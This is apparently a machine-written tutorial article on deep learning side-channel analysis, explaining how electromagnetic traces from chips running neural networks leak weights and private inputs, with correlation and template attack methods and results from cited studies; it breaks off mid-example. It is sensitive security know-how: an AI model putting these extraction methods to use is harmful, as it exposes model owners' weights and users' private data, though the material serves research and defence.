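# Deep learning side-channel analysis of neural network inference from raw electromagnetic traces

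## Background: electromagnetic traces and what they can reveal about a neural network

Side-channel analysis is the study of what an observer can learn about a computation from its physical by-products, such as the time it takes, the power it draws or the electromagnetic field around the chip. A by-product that carries information about the data is called a side channel. Cryptographers developed its methods to recover secret keys from smart cards. Researchers have since applied them to neural networks, which now run on phones, cameras and small computers that a stranger can get close to.

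In deep learning side-channel analysis (DLSCA), a neural network interprets the recorded signal. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) applied this technique to image classifiers in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*. They recorded the electromagnetic signal of a chip while it classified pictures using one neural network (the victim network). They then labeled each recording with the class of the picture and trained a second network (the attack network) to predict the class from the recording alone. Their method, ScaAR, requires no knowledge of the victim network's parameters or implementation.

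### Why emissions depend on data

A digital chip computes with transistors, tiny switches whose voltages represent 0 or 1. In CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, current ideally flows only when a logic state changes, and a clock sets when changes happen (Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, *The EM Side–Channel(s)*, 2002). These bursts of current consume power and produce a changing magnetic field. The number of transistors that switch at a given clock tick depends partly on the data being processed. For example, more transistors may switch when an adder adds the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9, which each contain five 1s in binary, than when it adds 01 and 00 (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, *Introduction to differential power analysis*, 2011). The type of operation also matters, because a processor may use one circuit to add and another to load a number from memory.

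Any single bit has only a small effect. Kocher and colleagues recorded a smart card's power draw during 4,000 encryptions of random messages with one known key, and compared the readings at the moment the card computes a particular byte. On a scale from 0 to 255, the readings averaged 116.9 when the last bit of that byte was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. The standard deviation was about 10 in both groups, so the two sets of readings overlap heavily. Guessing the bit from which side of the midpoint a single reading fell on would be right about six times in ten. Over thousands of readings, the difference between the averages is clear, because the chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings.

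An attacker can accumulate weak evidence about a cipher's key by recording many encryptions, because each one uses the same key. A classifier may process a given picture only once, but that single inference involves a very large number of operations on the picture. A method that combines the trace's weak dependence on the picture at many instants can therefore, in principle, work from a single recording.

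### What the probe and the oscilloscope record

A power measurement gives only the net current into the device at each instant. The electromagnetic field offers several views because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, each component that carries current produces its own emissions. Some emissions come directly from the currents the designer intended. Others arise accidentally when a data signal couples into a strong periodic signal nearby, often the clock, and modulates it much as speech modulates a radio carrier. These modulated signals can travel, and the same team found compromising ones from a cryptographic accelerator in a server at distances of up to forty feet.

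Most recordings relevant to DLSCA are made from much closer. A near-field probe is a small antenna, often a loop of wire, that the tester places within about a wavelength of the source, and in practice right against the circuit board. The changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the loop, an amplifier usually boosts it, and an oscilloscope measures it at regular intervals. A trace is the stored list of amplitudes from one run of a computation. The oscilloscope that Liu and colleagues used took 2.5 billion samples a second, or 25 per cycle of the 100 MHz clock on one of their chips.

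A single trace can contain millions of samples. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded a small language model running on a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer. One step of the model's work lasted about 22.5 milliseconds and produced about 11.25 million samples.

A trace does not mark where one operation ends and the next begins. Each sample is a sum over everything active near the probe at that moment, which on a computer with an ordinary operating system includes other programs and scheduled interrupts. Analysts have traditionally dealt with this by averaging repeated runs and picking out the informative instants by hand. A raw trace is used whole, without either step. It may still be aligned, meaning shifted so that the same operation falls at the same sample in every trace, but Liu and colleagues did not align theirs.

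### Where the input, the weights and the output sit

A neural network is a chain of layers, and the basic unit of a layer is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products, adds one more number *b* called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*, the activation:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The most widely used activation, ReLU, keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases until the network gives the right answers on labelled examples. Inference is the use of the trained network on new data, and the attacker records traces during this stage. The weights stay the same in every run, while the input changes.

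An image classifier takes a list of pixel values as the input to its first layer. This is often a convolution layer, which slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. A kernel of 3 by 3 pixels over three colour channels has 27 weights. Applying it at every position of a 32 by 32 picture takes 27,648 multiplications, and a layer normally has many kernels. The results of each layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score, such as "dog".

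The network uses pixel values only near the beginning, uses weights in every layer that has them, and produces the output only at the end. Each product in the first layer combines one pixel value with one weight, so the emission at the moment it is computed depends on both. Someone who knows one of them can use the emission to test guesses about the other. These products, like all numbers computed along the way, are called intermediate values.

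### What an attacker may want

The survey *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) sorts physical attacks on neural networks by whether the attacker wants the architecture, the parameters (mainly the weights) or the inputs.

A network's architecture comprises the number, types and sizes of its layers and their activation functions. Companies often keep it secret, and attackers also use it to recover the weights. Every weight-recovery attack in the survey by Horváth and colleagues either extracts the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already has it. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) describes extracting the architecture from the magnetic field of a GPU, the type of processor on which most large networks run.

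Weights are the product of expensive training and of proprietary data that a competitor may not have. They are also a far larger secret than a cipher key. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) contrasts a key's short, fixed length with the millions or billions of parameters in a network. *Kraken* (2026) describes a recent attack on weights that uses emissions from a GPU and assumes that the attacker knows the inputs.

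An attacker may also target the data of the person using the network, who is then the victim, and may have no interest in the network itself. *I Know What You See* (2018) reconstructed images of handwritten digits from the power consumption of a chip that was classifying them. The network's output can be as sensitive as its input, for example when it is a diagnosis.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker often does not need the exact picture. An attack on a cipher has to find exact values because only one key opens it, but with a medical record, revealing that the patient has a certain disease may be harmful by itself. Liu and colleagues therefore target an attribute, a property of the victim network's input or output that someone may want to keep private.

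A colour photo of a dog at 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3), each between 0 and 255, or 24,576 bits before compression. The photo's attribute is "dog", and a tester can attach that word as an attribute label to the trace recorded while the victim network processed the photo. If there are ten equally common classes, the label conveys about 3.3 bits. The label does not specify the pixels, the weights, any intermediate value or when the dog affected the trace. Semantic leakage is the disclosure of what kind of data a chip processed, as opposed to the exact values.

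The smaller goal makes the attack easier to set up, because whoever chose the photo knows its label. It also limits what the attacker can learn, because an attack network trained in the ordinary way on ten classes will assign one of those ten to every trace, even if the photo shows something else. The input attribute can also differ from the output attribute. If the victim network mistakes the dog for a cat, the input attribute is "dog" and the output attribute is "cat", so readers need to know which one the attack network had to predict to interpret a claimed accuracy.

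### Reading a trace by eye

Simple power analysis extracts information without statistics, by interpreting the shape of one or a few traces. It is called simple electromagnetic analysis when the signal comes from a probe. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999), which set out the method, shows a smart card's trace in which all 16 rounds of the DES cipher are plainly visible. In a straightforward implementation of the RSA cipher, an observer can read the key from the trace, because the chip performs an extra multiplication only where a key bit is 1, and a multiplication looks different from a squaring.

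The repeated structure of a neural network shows up in the same way. Alhalawani and colleagues picked out the 16 main blocks of their language model, one after another, in the trace of a single generated word fragment. Such patterns reveal the architecture, but the user's data normally has a subtler effect on the trace, because an ordinary image classifier performs much the same sequence of operations whatever the picture shows.

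Liu and colleagues found a case where the trace also depends on the input data. Their target was an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, on a commercial ZCU104 board. It ran SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier. They fed it an all-zero image and then an ordinary one, and the two traces differed clearly, as a close-up of the first part shows. They suggest that the chip may skip multiplications by zero to save work, which is plausible but unconfirmed because the accelerator's design is confidential. The traces could also differ without any skipping, because a multiplication circuit switches fewer transistors when one factor is always zero.

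The comparison with an all-zero input shows that this chip's emissions depend on the input, but it is an extreme case because real photos are not all zeros. Photos of a dog and a cat both contain thousands of varied non-zero values, and two photos of dogs may differ from each other as much as a photo of a dog differs from one of a cat. Separating these classes requires many examples and a method that can find what the traces of one class have in common.

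### The profiling phase and the attack phase

A profiled attack learns from labelled examples and has two phases. In the profiling phase, the attacker runs the victim network on a device he controls, using pictures he chooses. He records a trace for each picture, attaches the attribute labels, and trains the attack network on these pairs. In the attack phase, he records traces from the target device while someone else uses it. These traces have no labels, so the attack network predicts the label from each trace.

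The victim network runs on the chip under observation and takes pixel values as input. The attack network runs on the attacker's own computer, possibly much later. It takes a list of amplitudes as input and never receives the picture. The two networks are easy to confuse because both output scores for the same classes and both may be convolutional. In the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, the attack network has four layers and slides its kernels along the time axis of the trace.

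Accounts differ on how much the attacker must know while profiling. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, describe an attacker with an exact copy of the system and full knowledge of the victim network's implementation. Liu and colleagues do not require knowledge of the implementation, and they require only a device "sufficiently similar" to the target. This is still a substantial assumption, and a published accuracy may not test it. For their main results, they used a held-out tenth of their collected traces as the attack set, which is an easier test than attacking a second device that belongs to someone else.

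Méndez Real and Salvador also call every profiled attack a template attack. In most of the literature, that name refers only to attacks that fit a multivariate normal distribution to the traces of each class, and DLSCA is a separate kind of profiled attack.

### Origins

In June 1998, Kocher (1998) made power analysis public in *Differential Power Analysis*, a mailing-list message announcing that a smart card's power consumption is statistically correlated with the operations it performs. Suresh Chari, Josyula Rao and Pankaj Rohatgi introduced template attacks in 2002, and in 2015 and 2016 researchers used neural networks to break protected ciphers. Neural networks themselves became targets in about 2018. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered the layers, activation functions and weights of a small network on a microcontroller, and showed that an attacker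 who knows the network can recover an input from a single measurement. They largely used methods from cipher analysis, such as correlating measured signals with guesses about exact values.

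## Correlation attacks: testing guesses about exact values

A correlation attack recovers a secret number by trying every value it could have. For each guess, the attacker predicts how strong the signal would have been in every recorded run if that guess were right. He then checks which guess's predictions correlate best with the real traces. Eric Brier, Christophe Clavier and Francis Olivier described the method for ciphers in 2004, and most physical attacks on the weights of neural networks use some form of it.

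### The four steps

The attacker first picks an intermediate value that depends on both known data and the secret. In a neural network, the natural choice is the product of a known input and an unknown weight. The value should depend on as few secret bits as possible, because each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. A single 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, which a computer can try quickly. A neuron's finished output depends on all of its weights, which have too many possible combinations to try.

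The attacker then needs a leakage model, an assumed rule for predicting signal strength from the intermediate value. Most published work uses one of two rules. The Hamming weight of a number is the count of 1s in its binary form, and it usually fits when a value travels along a bus's shared wires. The Hamming distance between two numbers is the count of bits in which they differ, and it fits when a register, a small store inside the processor, replaces one value with the next. If a register holding 9 (binary 1001) takes the value 15 (1111), two bits flip, so the Hamming distance is 2, although the Hamming weight of 15 is 4.

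In the third step, the attacker computes Pearson's correlation coefficient between the predictions for each guess *g* and the amplitudes at each time sample *t*:

r(g, t) = Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)² × Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here hᵢ is the predicted leakage for trace *i* under guess *g*, sᵢ is the amplitude of trace *i* at sample *t*, and h̄ and s̄ are the averages over all traces. The coefficient is 1 when the amplitudes rise linearly with the predictions, −1 when they fall linearly, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. The formula compares sample *t* of one trace with sample *t* of all the others, so the traces must be aligned.

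Finally, he keeps the guess with the highest coefficient. Many analysts ignore the sign, because turning a probe around inverts the signal.

### A worked example

Suppose a chip multiplies the known inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 by a secret weight that is either 3 or 5, and the leakage is the number of 1-bits in the product. The last column gives the amplitude at one sample in each of the four traces.

| Input | Product if weight is 3 | 1-bits | Product if weight is 5 | 1-bits | Measured |
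|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 | 2.9 |

For weight 3, the numerator is 2.975 and the denominator is about 3.00, so the correlation is about 0.99. For weight 5, the numerator is −0.2 and the denominator is about 2.56, which gives a correlation of about −0.08, so the attacker keeps 3.

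Doubling every reading or adding ten to each would leave both coefficients unchanged, so the attacker does not need to know how many millivolts correspond to one bit.

Four traces would not be enough in practice. With four readings of pure noise, about one guess in 200 reaches a correlation of 0.99 by chance, and a real search may cover tens of thousands of guesses. Chance correlations shrink roughly with the square root of the number of traces, to a typical size of about 0.01 with 10,000 traces and about 0.0002 with 20 million. On a noisy chip, the true correlation can be so small that it only stands out after millions of traces.

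Some guesses remain tied no matter how many traces are used. If the weight were 6, the products would be 6, 18, 30 and 42. In binary, these are the products for weight 3 with a zero added at the end, so they contain the same number of 1s, and the predictions for 3 and 6 are identical. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) advises against attacking the first product because the predictions for some different weights correlate perfectly with one another. The remedy is to attack a later value, after the chip has added something to the product.

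### From one weight to a whole layer

A chip usually computes a neuron's weighted sum term by term and keeps a running total in a register:

zⱼ = zⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ, starting from z₀ = 0

An attacker who knows the inputs and has already recovered the earlier weights can calculate zⱼ₋₁. He then only has to guess wⱼ, for instance by predicting the Hamming distance between zⱼ₋₁ and zⱼ. He recovers the neuron's weights one at a time in this way. Once he has all the weights in a layer, he calculates its outputs, which become the known inputs for attacking the next layer.

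The procedure requires knowing the architecture and the order in which the chip adds its terms. It is also fragile, because a wrong weight can distort the predictions for later weights.

### Results on microcontrollers and GPUs

CSI NN (Batina et al., USENIX Security 2019) established this approach on microcontrollers running at 20 and 84 MHz. Batina and colleagues distinguished activation functions separately, by how long each took to compute. Such microcontrollers execute instructions largely one after another, so little else disturbs the signal while they update a running total.

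A GPU runs hundreds of threads, or parallel strands of a program, and their timing varies from run to run. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to the GPUs of two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They first studied a device of their own, disassembling the compiled code to learn the order in which it adds up the products. They then found the samples that depend on one weight by comparing traces in which that weight was fixed with traces in which it was random.

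For the attack, they removed the heatsink, placed a probe beside capacitors near the chip, and recorded inferences on known random inputs. They aligned the traces separately around each sample they had found. The Jetson Nano used 16-bit floating-point weights, and the team tried all 35,330 possible values between −5 and 5.

These figures come from the October 2024 revision of the paper, which Horvath and colleagues published in final form at USENIX Security in 2025. Recovering a weight on the Jetson Nano required up to 20 million traces. Recording them took ten days and aligning them took another one or two, but the same traces can be used to recover every weight. Each weight then took about six minutes of computing. On the Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, 3 million traces were enough and recording took one day.

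Horvath and colleagues report extracting 9,564 parameters from two layers on the first device and 316 from one layer on the second. Their target network, EfficientNet-B0, has millions. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one machine more than eleven years, although the work is easy to split among many machines. The team considers a full extraction beyond its own resources but feasible for a well-funded company or state. The team also gave the network random weights instead of trained ones, a choice later researchers have questioned.

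*Kraken* describes a more efficient attack on Tensor Cores, the circuits that newer GPUs use to multiply matrices. In the attacked network, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs. The leakage model therefore adds up the bit flips in all 16 results, which matches the measured signal better than tracking one result. The network also reuses the weight at several other moments as its kernel moves across the image, and the attack can combine the signal from these moments within each trace.

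The team used this method to recover all 288 first-layer weights of a small two-layer network on an Orin Nano. The paper gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. For one weight, combining data from three instants ranked the correct guess first after about 10,000 traces. The attack relied on chosen inputs because each result depended on four 8-bit weights, which allow about four billion combinations. The team set three of the four inputs to zero and attacked the remaining weight alone.

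The same paper reports a test from a metre away, through glass, on a desktop GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The team assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights of a group, then used 2 million traces to search for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. The correct value ranked first in one weight matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. The team describes this as a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

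### Many multiplications at once

Brosch and colleagues studied how much parallel computation it takes to defeat a correlation attack when the attacker measures only the chip's total power. Their design is a row of identical units, each with a multiplier, an adder and a register. All units receive the same input at once, and each multiplies it by a different weight, as when hardware computes several neurons of one layer together.

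In a simulation without measurement noise, the correct guess no longer ranked first once there were about 15 units. On an FPGA, the attack failed with eight units, even with 100,000 traces. The team had slowed the chip to 1 MHz so that the power signals from consecutive clock cycles would not overlap. With a single unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover two weights together.

Recording more traces is unlikely to help, because in this design the disturbance comes from units that process the same input as the target. Their power use rises and falls partly in step with the predictions for wrong weights, so it doesn't average out the way ordinary noise, which is unrelated to the input, does. In the simulation, the right guess kept a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 even with many units, but some wrong guesses scored higher. Parallel parts of a cipher usually work on different inputs,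 so this problem seldom arises there.

The GPUs in *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* perform far more than 15 multiplications at once. Brosch and colleagues expect that a probe over a small area of the chip can get around their limit. That fits *Kraken*, where the probe sat at one section of the GPU. It fits *BarraCUDA* less well, because a probe beside supply capacitors does not isolate a few multipliers. A likelier explanation is that GPU threads work on different parts of the picture, so their products disturb the signal more like ordinary noise, which more traces can overcome. The limits of eight and 15 therefore apply to hardware that feeds one input to every unit, and other designs may be vulnerable even above them.

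### Why trained weights are harder to recover than cipher keys

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of *BarraCUDA*'s five authors, simulates an attacker who receives the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step, without noise. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key for AES, the standard cipher, but still had some weights wrong after 150,000 traces from a trained image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

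Rounding is one cause. A 16-bit floating-point number stores only ten binary digits after the leading one, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, from about 0.001 between 1 and 2 to about 0.008 between 8 and 16. When the chip adds a small product to a large running total, rounding removes the last digits of the product. Two neighbouring weights can then produce the same total and the same leakage. On average, this happened for about a quarter of the inputs at the first weight of a kernel, about half at the second, and nearly all at the last positions. Attacks on ciphers do not have this problem, because a small change in the key changes the result thoroughly.

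The attack also works less well when a layer's inputs vary little, because correlation separates guesses by how the signal changes from one input to the next. A classifier discards detail as it works towards a label, so its deeper layers receive less varied values, many of them zero. Qaiss and colleagues made fewer errors when they used real photographs as inputs than when they used random pixels. The attack did worst on untrained networks with random weights, where, with 10,000 traces, it got every weight from the fourth or fifth layer onwards wrong.

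An attacker who only wants a working copy has an easier task, because many small errors do not change the classification. With 5,000 noise-free traces, the copy of the eight-layer network was about as accurate as the original. VGG-11, a classifier with 11 layers, required 20,000 traces, and 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract.

The team then added noise. To choose a realistic level, they simulated the *BarraCUDA* setting and adjusted the noise until the success rate was consistent with the original results. With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered about 86 percent of 864 first-layer weights and 76 percent of 288 second-layer weights. The weights were random, and the team supplied the true earlier values at every step.

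The team kept the noise and the number of traces the same but switched to trained weights and natural images, and let the attacker's errors carry forward. The attacker recovered 34 percent of the first-layer weights and less than 2 percent of the second-layer weights. The noise level is an estimate, because the team could not calculate it directly from the *BarraCUDA* data. But the gap is large enough that anyone judging a weight-extraction claim should check whether the weights came from training and whether errors could accumulate.

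### Why an attribute does not fit

There is no obvious way to apply a correlation attack when the secret is an attribute such as "dog", because a leakage model requires a number that the chip handles at a particular moment. At a given multiplication, the pixel value may be 12 for one photo of a dog and 240 for another, so no formula predicts an amplitude from the label "dog". The scores in the last layer are more closely tied to the class, but the attacker cannot calculate them in advance without the weights.

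A tester could label every dog trace 1 and every other trace 0, then correlate these labels with the amplitude at each time sample. The correlation would show whether dog traces have a higher or lower average amplitude at that sample. Such a difference is a useful sign of leakage, but a single difference in averages may be of very little help in classifying one new trace. Template attacks go further by describing the traces of each class as a statistical distribution.

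An attacker could also recover the input picture itself by testing guesses about the inputs instead of the weights. This requires knowing the weights of at least the first layer and the order in which the chip uses them. That is realistic for a model whose weights are public. For a company's private network, the attacker would first have to extract the weights, a difficult task that Qaiss and colleagues studied.

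An attacker who knows the weights and wants to recover a user's input has far less data than one trying to recover the weights. The chip uses the same secret weights in every inference, so Horvath and colleagues could use up to 20 million traces to recover one weight. Their attack requires varying inputs that the attacker knows. A user's photo is a new secret at each inference, so the attacker may have only one trace of it.

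The attacker can still exploit repetition within that single trace, because the chip multiplies each pixel by many weights. In the small network from *Kraken*, the first layer has 32 kernels of nine weights each, so the chip multiplies each pixel at most 288 times. With 288 readings, correlations that arise by chance have a spread of about 0.06, roughly 260 times the spread with 20 million readings. 288 readings may be enough on a slow microcontroller with a clear signal, as in the input recovery by Batina and colleagues, but are unlikely to be enough on a GPU where finding one weight takes millions of traces.

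DLSCA obtains its repetition in the profiling phase instead, from many different photos that share a label.

### Exact values and the source of a leak

A successful correlation attack recovers the actual value inside the chip. A tester can load recovered weights into a copy of the network and compare its outputs with those of the original. An attack network trained on attribute labels would not recover any weights or pixels, even if its predictions were perfect.

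Correlation also helps the attacker identify which operation leaks, because each prediction is for a particular value at a particular step. An attack network's accuracy alone shows only that the trace contains information about the label. Brosch and colleagues found that, on their FPGA, the correct guess did not rank first at the first multiplication, even with a single unit. They attributed this to the simultaneous loading of the next input, which dominated the signal. At the next step, the predicted bit flips in the register no longer resembled the effect of loading an input. The correct pair of weights narrowly ranked first, with a correlation of about 0.79 against 0.77 for the best wrong pair.

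The attack in *BarraCUDA* exploits a running total that starts from zero, so Horvath and colleagues propose defending against it by starting the total from the neuron's bias instead. For 16-bit values, an attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to about four billion.

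## Template attacks: a statistical model of each class

In a template attack, the attacker learns from examples what the traces of each class look like, so he does not need a leakage model. In the profiling phase, he calculates the average trace of each class and a measure of how individual traces vary around it. Together these form the class's template. He then assigns a new trace to the class whose template makes that trace most probable.

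In *Template Attacks* (2002), Chari, Rao and Rohatgi designed the method for attackers who can get only one or a few traces involving a given secret. Earlier attacks averaged noise away over many runs. Chari and colleagues instead measured the noise precisely, because an attacker who knows how it behaves can pick out a much weaker signal.

### Building and matching templates

The attacker first selects points of interest, the time samples that depend on the secret. Chari and colleagues calculate the average trace of each class and keep the samples where these averages differ most. With *m* points of interest, each trace becomes a list **x** of *m* numbers.

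From the *n* profiling traces of class *k*, the attacker then estimates a mean vector x̄ₖ, which holds the average amplitude at each point, and a covariance matrix Sₖ:

Sₖ = 1/(n − 1) × Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)(xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)ᵀ

The covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of points. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual points. An off-diagonal entry is positive if its two points tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls.

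The template treats the traces of a class as draws from a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several numbers at once. Its density is:

f(x | k) = exp( −½ (x − x̄ₖ)ᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ (x − x̄ₖ) ) / √( (2π)ᵐ |Sₖ| )

Here Sₖ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and |Sₖ| is its determinant, a single number that grows with the overall spread. To classify a new trace, the attacker takes the logarithm of the density for each class, leaves out the part that is the same for all classes, and chooses the class with the highest score:

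score(k) = −½ log |Sₖ| − ½ (x − x̄ₖ)ᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ (x − x̄ₖ)

If some classes are more common than others, the attacker adds the logarithm of each class's frequency. If he has several traces of the same secret, he adds up their scores, but he usually gets only one trace for a user's photo.

Using the logarithm also prevents a numerical failure. Choudary and Kuhn (2014), in *Efficient Template Attacks*, point out that double-precision numbers cannot hold the exponential of anything above about 710, a limit that long traces easily exceed. They also correct a published instruction to choose the class whose log density has the smallest absolute value. The correct choice is the class with the largest log density, because log densities can be positive or negative.

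The covariance matrix lets a template correct for noise that samples share. Suppose one sample averages 0 for class A and 2 for class B, with noise of standard deviation 1. A second sample has the same average for both classes, but its noise has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in the first. A rule that uses only the first sample errs in about 16 percent of cases. A template that uses both errs in about 1 percent, because it in effect estimates most of the first sample's noise from the second sample and subtracts it.

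Chari and colleagues saw a similar improvement in practice. They attacked the key setup of the RC4 cipher, which a well-designed system runs only once per key, using 42 points of interest. When they treated the points as independent, they misclassified up to 35 percent of the traces for some similar keys. They then built templates with full covariance matrices for ten deliberately similar values of the first key byte, and these identified the right value from a single trace 99.3 percent of the time on average and 98.1 percent of the time for the hardest value.

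### When the method is optimal

Chari and colleagues call template attacks the "strongest form of side channel attack possible in an information theoretic sense". This is true of the general principle of choosing the class that makes the trace most probable, if the attacker knows the true probabilities. The formula above meets that condition only if the traces of each class follow a normal distribution and the attacker has estimated its mean and covariance well. In that case, with equally common classes, no other rule using the same samples has a lower error rate.

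For two equally common classes with the same covariance matrix S, Chari and colleagues also give the error rate:

error = ½ erfc( Δ / (2√2) ), where Δ² = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₂)

The function erfc falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows. Δ is the distance between the two class means in units of the noise. In the example with two samples, Δ is 2 for the first sample alone and about 4.6 for both together. If the class means coincide, Δ is 0 and the error is 50 percent, no better than guessing.

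### Sharing one covariance matrix

Estimating a separate covariance matrix for every class takes many traces. If the noise behaves in the same way whatever the class, the attacker can average the matrices of all K classes into a single pooled covariance matrix:

S_pooled = 1/(K(n − 1)) × Σₖ Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)(xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)ᵀ

The determinant is now the same for every class, so it drops out of the comparison. The attacker chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the trace by Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the noise is large. The rule also becomes linear, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the amplitudes plus a constant.

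Choudary and Kuhn tested a pooled covariance matrix on supply-current traces from an 8-bit microcontroller as it loaded one of 256 byte values. A statistical test rejected the assumption that the 256 covariance matrices were equal. Pooling still gave better results than separate matrices, presumably because it introduced less error than estimating each matrix from fewer traces.

They expected the matrices to be similar because subtracting the class mean leaves mostly noise unrelated to the byte. That reasoning does not apply to attributes, because two amplitudes might rise and fall together across photos of dogs but move in opposite directions across photos of cats. A separate covariance matrix for each class can capture this difference, which pooling would average out.

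### More samples than traces

Suppose a tester has 9,000 profiling traces, each 500,000 samples long, divided equally among ten classes. A covariance matrix for the whole trace has 500,000 × 500,001 / 2 distinct entries, or about 1.25 × 10¹¹. Storing them at eight bytes each takes about a terabyte.

The covariance matrix has no inverse, so a larger disk would not solve the problem. Each class has 900 traces, which can differ from their mean in at most 899 independent directions. The estimated spread is exactly zero in the hundreds of thousands of remaining directions, so computing the inverse would mean dividing by zero.

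Choudary and Kuhn show that the number of traces per class must exceed the number of samples, and in practice more are needed because neighbouring samples are so similar. With 1,250 samples, they needed at least 3,000 traces for each byte value. Pooling relaxes the requirement because the traces from all classes count towards it. But 9,000 traces in ten classes vary in at most 8,990 directions around their class means, far fewer than 500,000.

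Adjusted estimates of the covariance matrix can be inverted even when there are too few traces to invert the ordinary estimate. Choudary and Kuhn obtained an invertible matrix with one such estimate, by Ledoit and Wolf, but they consider pooling much better where it is possible. An adjusted estimate relies on an assumption about the noise wherever the traces provide too little information, which here would be almost the whole matrix. The usual remedy is to shorten the traces before fitting the templates.

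### What selection and compression can discard

One way to shorten a trace is to keep only the samples with a high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR(t) = variance of the class means at sample t / average variance within the classes at sample t

In the smart-card readings of Kocher and colleagues, the variance of the two means is 6.25 and the variance within each group is about 100, so the SNR is about 0.06. The tester calculates the SNR at every sample and keeps the samples where it exceeds a threshold.

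SNR rates each sample separately. In the earlier example, the second sample would score zero because its average is the same for both classes, but dropping it would raise the error from about 1 percent back to 16 percent. Choosing the samples with the highest SNR can also yield many neighbouring samples that carry nearly the same information. Some analysts avoid this by keeping at most one sample per clock cycle, but Choudary and Kuhn found that this is not the best choice in general.

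Another way is to combine samples. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the trace with a few weighted sums of all its samples. In *Template Attacks in Principal Subspaces* (2006), Archambeau, Peeters and colleagues choose the weights from the class averages. The first sum, or component, follows the direction in which the averages differ most, and each later one does the same at right angles to the earlier ones. Ten averages differ in at most nine independent directions, so a trace of 500,000 samples shrinks to nine numbers or fewer. The computer can find these directions from a ten-by-ten matrix without building the one with 1.25 × 10¹¹ entries.

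Archambeau and colleagues tested this on a microcontroller running RC4, using ten similar keys and 500 profiling traces per key, each 300,000 samples long. The attack classified 88.7 percent of traces correctly with two components and 93.3 percent with seven. With 42 points of interest spaced at least one clock cycle apart, it classified 91.8 percent correctly. Halving the minimum spacing reduced accuracy to 80.5 percent, so the result with hand-picked points depended heavily on an arbitrary choice.

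Using fewer values also leaves fewer quantities to estimate. A template with *m* values has m(m + 3)/2 quantities to estimate, or 945 for 42 points. For seven components the formula gives 35, although the paper prints 70.

Using PCA assumes that whatever it discards is noise. Because it uses only the class averages, it would also drop the second sample in the earlier example. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis would keep that sample because it finds the weighted sums with the best ratio of class separation to noise. However, it requires inverting the pooled covariance matrix for the full trace, so a tester with 9,000 traces of 500,000 samples cannot apply it directly.

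Choudary and Kuhn got their best results overall with PCA and linear discriminant analysis. Like SNR, both rely on differences between class averages. They can therefore discard a sample that differs between classes only in some other way, such as how its values are distributed around the same average, before the tester fits any template.

### Why attributes strain the normal model

In an attack on an unprotected cipher, traces with the same label usually share the same intermediate value, such as the byte 167 loaded by the chip. Their amplitudes at the moment of loading differ mainly because of electrical noise and unrelated activity, and a normal distribution often describes this variation well.

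The label "dog" does not fix any such value, so much of the spread within the class comes from differences between photos. This spread need not be Gaussian, even across many photos. The amplitudes may form several clusters, for instance if a neuron responds strongly to some dogs and outputs zero for others.

Masked ciphers present a similar difficulty. Batina (2023) explains in *AI and Side-channel analysis* that masking splits a secret value into random shares, which the chip processes separately. The chip therefore represents the same secret with different numbers in every run.

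A constructed example with a single sample shows how badly normal templates can fail. In class A, the data contributes +1 or −1 to the amplitude, equally often. In class B, it contributes 0 half the time, and +1.414 or −1.414 a quarter of the time each. The electrical noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Values before noise | −1, +1 | −1.414, 0, +1.414 |
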